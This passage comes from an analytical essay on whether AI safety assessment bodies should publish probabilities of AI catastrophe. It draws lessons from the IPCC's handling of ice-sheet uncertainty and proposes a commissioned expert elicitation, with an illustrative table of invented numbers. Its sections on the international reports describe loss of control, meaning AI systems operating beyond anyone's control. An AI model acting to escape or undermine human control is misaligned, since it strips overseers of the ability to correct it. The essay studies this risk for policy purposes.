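The words also can't be multiplied along a chain. If each of five links is "likely" given the earlier ones, the probability of the whole chain could be anything from 13% to 100%. An AI assessment body could keep the confidence scale, but it would need a numerical probability for each link.

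### The ice sheets in the Sixth Assessment Report

The IPCC sometimes uses expert elicitations conducted by others. Nobody can yet reliably model how fast the Antarctic ice sheet would break up in a much warmer world. One theory is that once the floating ice shelves have gone, the tall ice cliffs behind them would collapse under their own weight and expose even taller ones.

For very high emissions, the 2021 volume gives a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100, based only on processes with at least medium confidence. It adds, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres can't be ruled out. These higher projections draw on a model in which ice cliffs collapse and on the 2018 elicitation by Bamber and colleagues. The summary shows the possibility as a dashed line outside the shaded range, and one chapter describes the events that could lead to it, starting with the early loss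 of the ice shelves.

This lets someone planning a footpath along the shore use the likely range, while someone siting a nuclear power station can look at the dashed line. The label "low confidence" means that the evidence is thin or the experts disagree, but it sounds like "unlikely". A body that published an extinction estimate with low confidence would have to explain the difference every time, and many newspapers would still misreport the estimate.

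### Whether the IPCC understates extreme outcomes

Sea level is also the main exhibit for critics who think the IPCC is too cautious. Its 2007 report projected a rise of 26 to 59 cm by the 2090s in the highest-emissions scenario, leaving out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets. The summary said that 59 cm was not an upper bound, but many readers took it for one. For high emissions, the top of the likely range for 2100 was 98 cm in the 2013 report and 101 cm in 2021. (The scenarios and baselines differ somewhat between reports.)

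O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections*, interviewed people involved in the 2007 IPCC report to find out why it gave no projection for the West Antarctic ice sheet when the previous report had. New observations had made the report's authors less certain, but how the IPCC had chosen them and how the writing groups worked together also contributed to the omission. In a 2013 paper with Keynyn Brysse, the same researchers argued that scientists' habits of restraint and scepticism lead them to err "on the side of least drama".

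The IPCC's record doesn't show a consistent bias towards caution. The same 2007 report overstated the danger when it wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues found in 2012 that sea level had been rising about 60% faster than the IPCC's central projection, but that its temperature projections had been about right. A longer comparison, by Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues in 2025, found a closer match on sea level. The IPCC's mid-1990s report had projected a rise of about 8 cm over the next thirty years, and the actual rise was about 9 cm. However, the report had underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by about 2 cm.

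The IPCC seems to do well on quantities that scientists understand and less well on processes its authors can't agree about, which tend to drop out of the headline range. This is a serious concern for assessing AI catastrophe, because experts can't agree about almost any link in the chain after the first.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley summit asked for a shared account of the science on advanced AI. An interim version appeared in 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led all three. The UK government, which helps to run the project, describes the 2025 edition as a synthesis of the current literature and the work of 100 experts.

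A team of more than 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read the early drafts, then senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel reviewed a combined draft. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the panel's members, who gave only technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the content, so no government could remove text. They made no policy recommendations.

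Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues trace much of the disagreement among experts to these three conditions but assign no probabilities to them. They call loss of control a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

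The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that researchers had described the paths from loss of control to catastrophe only in general terms. It also said that loss of control need not be catastrophic, and compared it to computer viruses, which have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet.

The 2025 edition reported that some experts thought loss of control within the next several years implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the outcome would be so severe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes this passage. The 2026 edition mentions only two groups, those who find such a loss of control implausible and those who find it likely enough to merit attention. The difference may reflect a shift in opinion or only a shorter summary. Readers could tell which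 if both editions had printed the spread of experts' probabilities.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. According to Minkara (2026), its 40 members serve from February 2026 to February 2029 and will report every year. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

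The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared on 1 July 2026, and a full report is due in 2027. The panel prepared the preliminary report in three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Members serve in a personal capacity. They decide on the text themselves, as the *International AI Safety Report*'s writers do.

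The panel warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes, and that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. It doesn't say how likely a catastrophe is or why it leaves this out. In a section on gaps in the evidence, the panel gives examples of subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions. These include productivity, jobs and biological misuse, but not loss of control.

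The panel's report gives no indication of how high the risk of extinction is or how much would be acceptable. At the launch, the United Nations (2026) quotes co-chair Bengio as saying that science can't guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That would be true whether the probability were 0.001% or 50%. His co-chair Ressa said that the risks to societies, security and the human species are "too high", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*, but judging a risk too high requires some idea of both its size and the acceptable level.

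### Why neither body gives a probability

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) comes closest to giving a reason. It says that little research assesses the risk of losing control, and that expert opinion can offer guidance but "cannot replace research". The 2026 edition also identifies a lack of detailed threat modelling and uncertainty estimation.

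This is a better reason to label an expert estimate clearly than to leave it out. Research on the later links may stay thin for many years, and governments will make decisions about AI in the meantime. Without a documented estimate, they will rely on an undocumented one, such as a figure somebody gave in an interview.

The mandates offer another possible explanation, since both bodies are supposed to synthesise existing research. However, this research includes surveys, tournaments and Delphi panels on AI catastrophe, so a table of their results, with the threshold and deadline for each, would have fitted either mandate. The table might also have been useful immediately. Beard and colleagues found that people who study existential risk often keep citing poorly made estimates when better ones exist, and an assessment body is well placed to identify the better ones.

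Both bodies do report elicited numbers on other questions. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study in which forecasters judged the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Economic forecasts differ by a factor of ten, so the UN panel takes a middle figure from a large elicitation, which put growth in US productivity at about 1.2% a year by 2030, or nearly 2% if AI advances rapidly.

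That elicitation also found that most of the experts' disagreement was within each scenario for AI progress. They differed more about how the economy would absorb AI than about how fast AI would advance. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, disagreement about extinction followed the same pattern.

One possible reason, which neither document states, is fear that a number for extinction would be quoted without its caveats. That fear is reasonable, since the 5% figure from the AI Impacts survey was quoted that way.

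### What an assessment body could add

An assessment body's findings carry more authority than a probability from a university team or a think tank, which is backed only by the people who made it. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said that he wanted the panel to be an "authoritative reference point" and that its assessment was going to every government.

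Limited US participation seriously weakens this legitimacy, however. The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies, and it voted against appointing the UN panel. The list of countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* includes China but not the United States. Two Americans sit on the UN panel, but as individuals. Findings that the US government feels free to ignore carry less weight than those of the IPCC, whose summaries American delegates have helped to approve.

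If the two bodies one day published similar probabilities, their agreement would not be much stronger evidence than a single estimate, because they are not independent. Bengio leads both, at least two other members of the UN panel were senior advisers to the 2026 edition, and the UN panel cites that edition repeatedly.

The UN panel's expertise is also concentrated in AI. Its members come from every region, and their disciplines include technical and applied AI, safety, infrastructure, policy and ethics, all of which are specialisms within the study of AI. Assessing the later steps on a path from AI to extinction requires epidemiologists, demographers and experts on food supply, whom the IPCC's method would bring in as chapter authors. The UN panel could consult such experts without making them members, and it already plans wider consultation.

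A harder problem is that the resolution limits the panel's mandate to non-military matters. The panel takes this to exclude autonomous weapons, as well as chemical and biological misuse insofar as it concerns the military. It therefore could not assess a chain of events that involves a state's bioweapons programme or a war that automated systems helped to start. Any total probability it produced would cover only some of the paths to extinction and should be titled accordingly. The *International AI Safety Report* doesn't have this restriction.

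The strongest advantage of a body that reports every year may be that it can ask the same questions each time, score those that have resolved, and show how opinion has moved. One forecast in the 2026 edition shows why this would help. Experts had given a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of a set of difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Five months later, the UN panel's report put the best score at 88%. The two documents describe the set of problems a little differently, but progress had clearly run well ahead of the median forecast. An assessment body could print such errors next to the same experts' new forecasts, whereas almost no p(doom) estimate comes with a record of the forecaster's past accuracy.

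### Slow cycles, political approval and a thin literature

The same example shows the danger of a slow cycle. Eight years separated the IPCC's last two volumes on physical science. Ice sheets change slowly enough for that interval, but a probability for the first link of an AI chain could be out of date before it was published. Both AI bodies have recognised the problem. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was the series' second supplement within a year, and the UN panel can issue short thematic briefs at any time.

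Three months is very little time to review a literature, and it would be too short for a careful elicitation with several panels. Estimates for different links also go out of date at different rates. A panel on AI capability might need to meet every six months, while a demographer's estimate of whether isolated populations could survive may stay valid for ten years.

Neither AI body has adopted line-by-line approval by governments, and for a probability of extinction they are probably right. If delegates had to agree on the number, a government with a large AI industry might push for a lower figure and one that wants a treaty might push for a higher one, and the result would not show what the experts believe. But governments that don't approve a finding haven't committed themselves to it, so it lacks some of the influence that an IPCC finding has.

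The most basic difficulty is that the literature is thin. The IPCC had thousands of papers on physical climate science to weigh against each other. For the step from losing control of an AI system to the death of everyone, there are scenarios, arguments and a few surveys, and reviewing these more carefully won't produce measurements. If the body reports only what the literature supports, it will say little about the later steps, much as the IPCC said little about fast-flowing ice in its 2007 report. If it fills the gap through private discussion among its members, outsiders won't be able to check how it reached its answer.

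### A commissioned elicitation

A hybrid would get round part of this problem. The assessment body would commission a structured elicitation from an independent team, publish everything, and then assess the result as one more piece of evidence. The IPCC came close to this with the ice sheets, except that it had to wait for researchers to run the elicitation on their own initiative. One way to divide the work is as follows:

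1. Governments comment on the outcome, the deadline and the wording of each link, and the body settles them before anyone has given an estimate.
2. The body writes the briefing for each panel from its own review of the research, including the disputes.
3. An independent team recruits the experts, trains and tests them, and runs the panels. Nobody who will later assess the results gives an estimate.
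4. The team publishes the individual answers without names, the reasons, the first-round results and the totals under several pooling rules.
5. The body compares the answers with other evidence and states its confidence in each link. Governments may publish objections, but they can't change the numbers.
6. The next edition scores whatever has resolved and repeats the questions.

Consulting governments about the questions gives them a stake in the exercise before they know which answer will suit them. They could still try to steer it, for example by insisting on a threshold for catastrophe so high that the probability is bound to look small. Publishing the rejected wordings would make that harder to hide.

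The body should report its confidence separately for each link, because a single label for the whole chain would hide where the evidence runs out. Here is how a published result might look for the five-link chain described earlier, with invented numbers:

| Link | Pooled probability | Middle half of answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability | 90% | 80–97% | High |
| 2. Misuse or misbehaviour | 60% | 30–85% | Medium |
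| 3. Institutional failure | 20% | 5–50% | Low |
| 4. Global harm | 10% | 1–35% | Low |
| 5. No survivors | 2% | 0.1–15% | Very low |

Multiplying the probabilities of the first four links gives about 1.1% for a global catastrophe, and including the fifth gives about 0.02% for extinction. Varying only the last link across its interquartile range, from 0.1% to 15%, moves the extinction figure from 0.001% to 0.16%. The body could report the 1.1% in its summary with low confidence and put the extinction figure in a chapter, with a note that the last link could change that figure by a factor of 150.

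It could also handle human choices as the IPCC does. Climate projections are conditional on an emissions scenario, and the IPCC doesn't normally assign probabilities to the scenarios. Bengio and colleagues already present four scenarios for AI by 2030, which the OECD developed with them, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The panels could answer for each scenario, once assuming today's safeguards and once assuming stronger ones.

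This would help with a problem Beard and colleagues raise, which is that assessing a risk can change it. If an official body announces a 10% chance of catastrophe and governments respond by tightening the rules, the 10% is no longer right. A figure that assumes unchanged safeguards doesn't become wrong when the safeguards change, and a government can compare it with the figure for stronger safeguards to see roughly how much the experts think those safeguards would reduce the risk.

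Unlike an ordinary research project, the hybrid would produce an official number that would become famous, and the experts on the next panel would have read it. Their answers could cluster around it for years without any new evidence, as could those of language models trained on the coverage. The body could commission two teams to judge the same link separately, or recruit some newcomers each year who give their estimates before seeing the previous edition's. Neither precaution would completely remove the earlier number's influence.

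The UN panel may not have the power to commission new research, because the resolution covers only synthesising and analysing existing research. The panel says it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, so they could ask for an elicitation. Otherwise a university or national academy could run one and publish it first, as Bamber and colleagues did. A trial looks easier to run through the *International AI Safety Report*, since its writers have worked with outside forecasters and one of its chapter leads, Malcolm Murray, also led SaferAI's study of ransomware.

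The third link, institutional failure, would be a good starting point for a trial, which needn't begin with extinction. This link is contested but can be partly tested, and health ministries would have a use for the answer whatever they think about AI.
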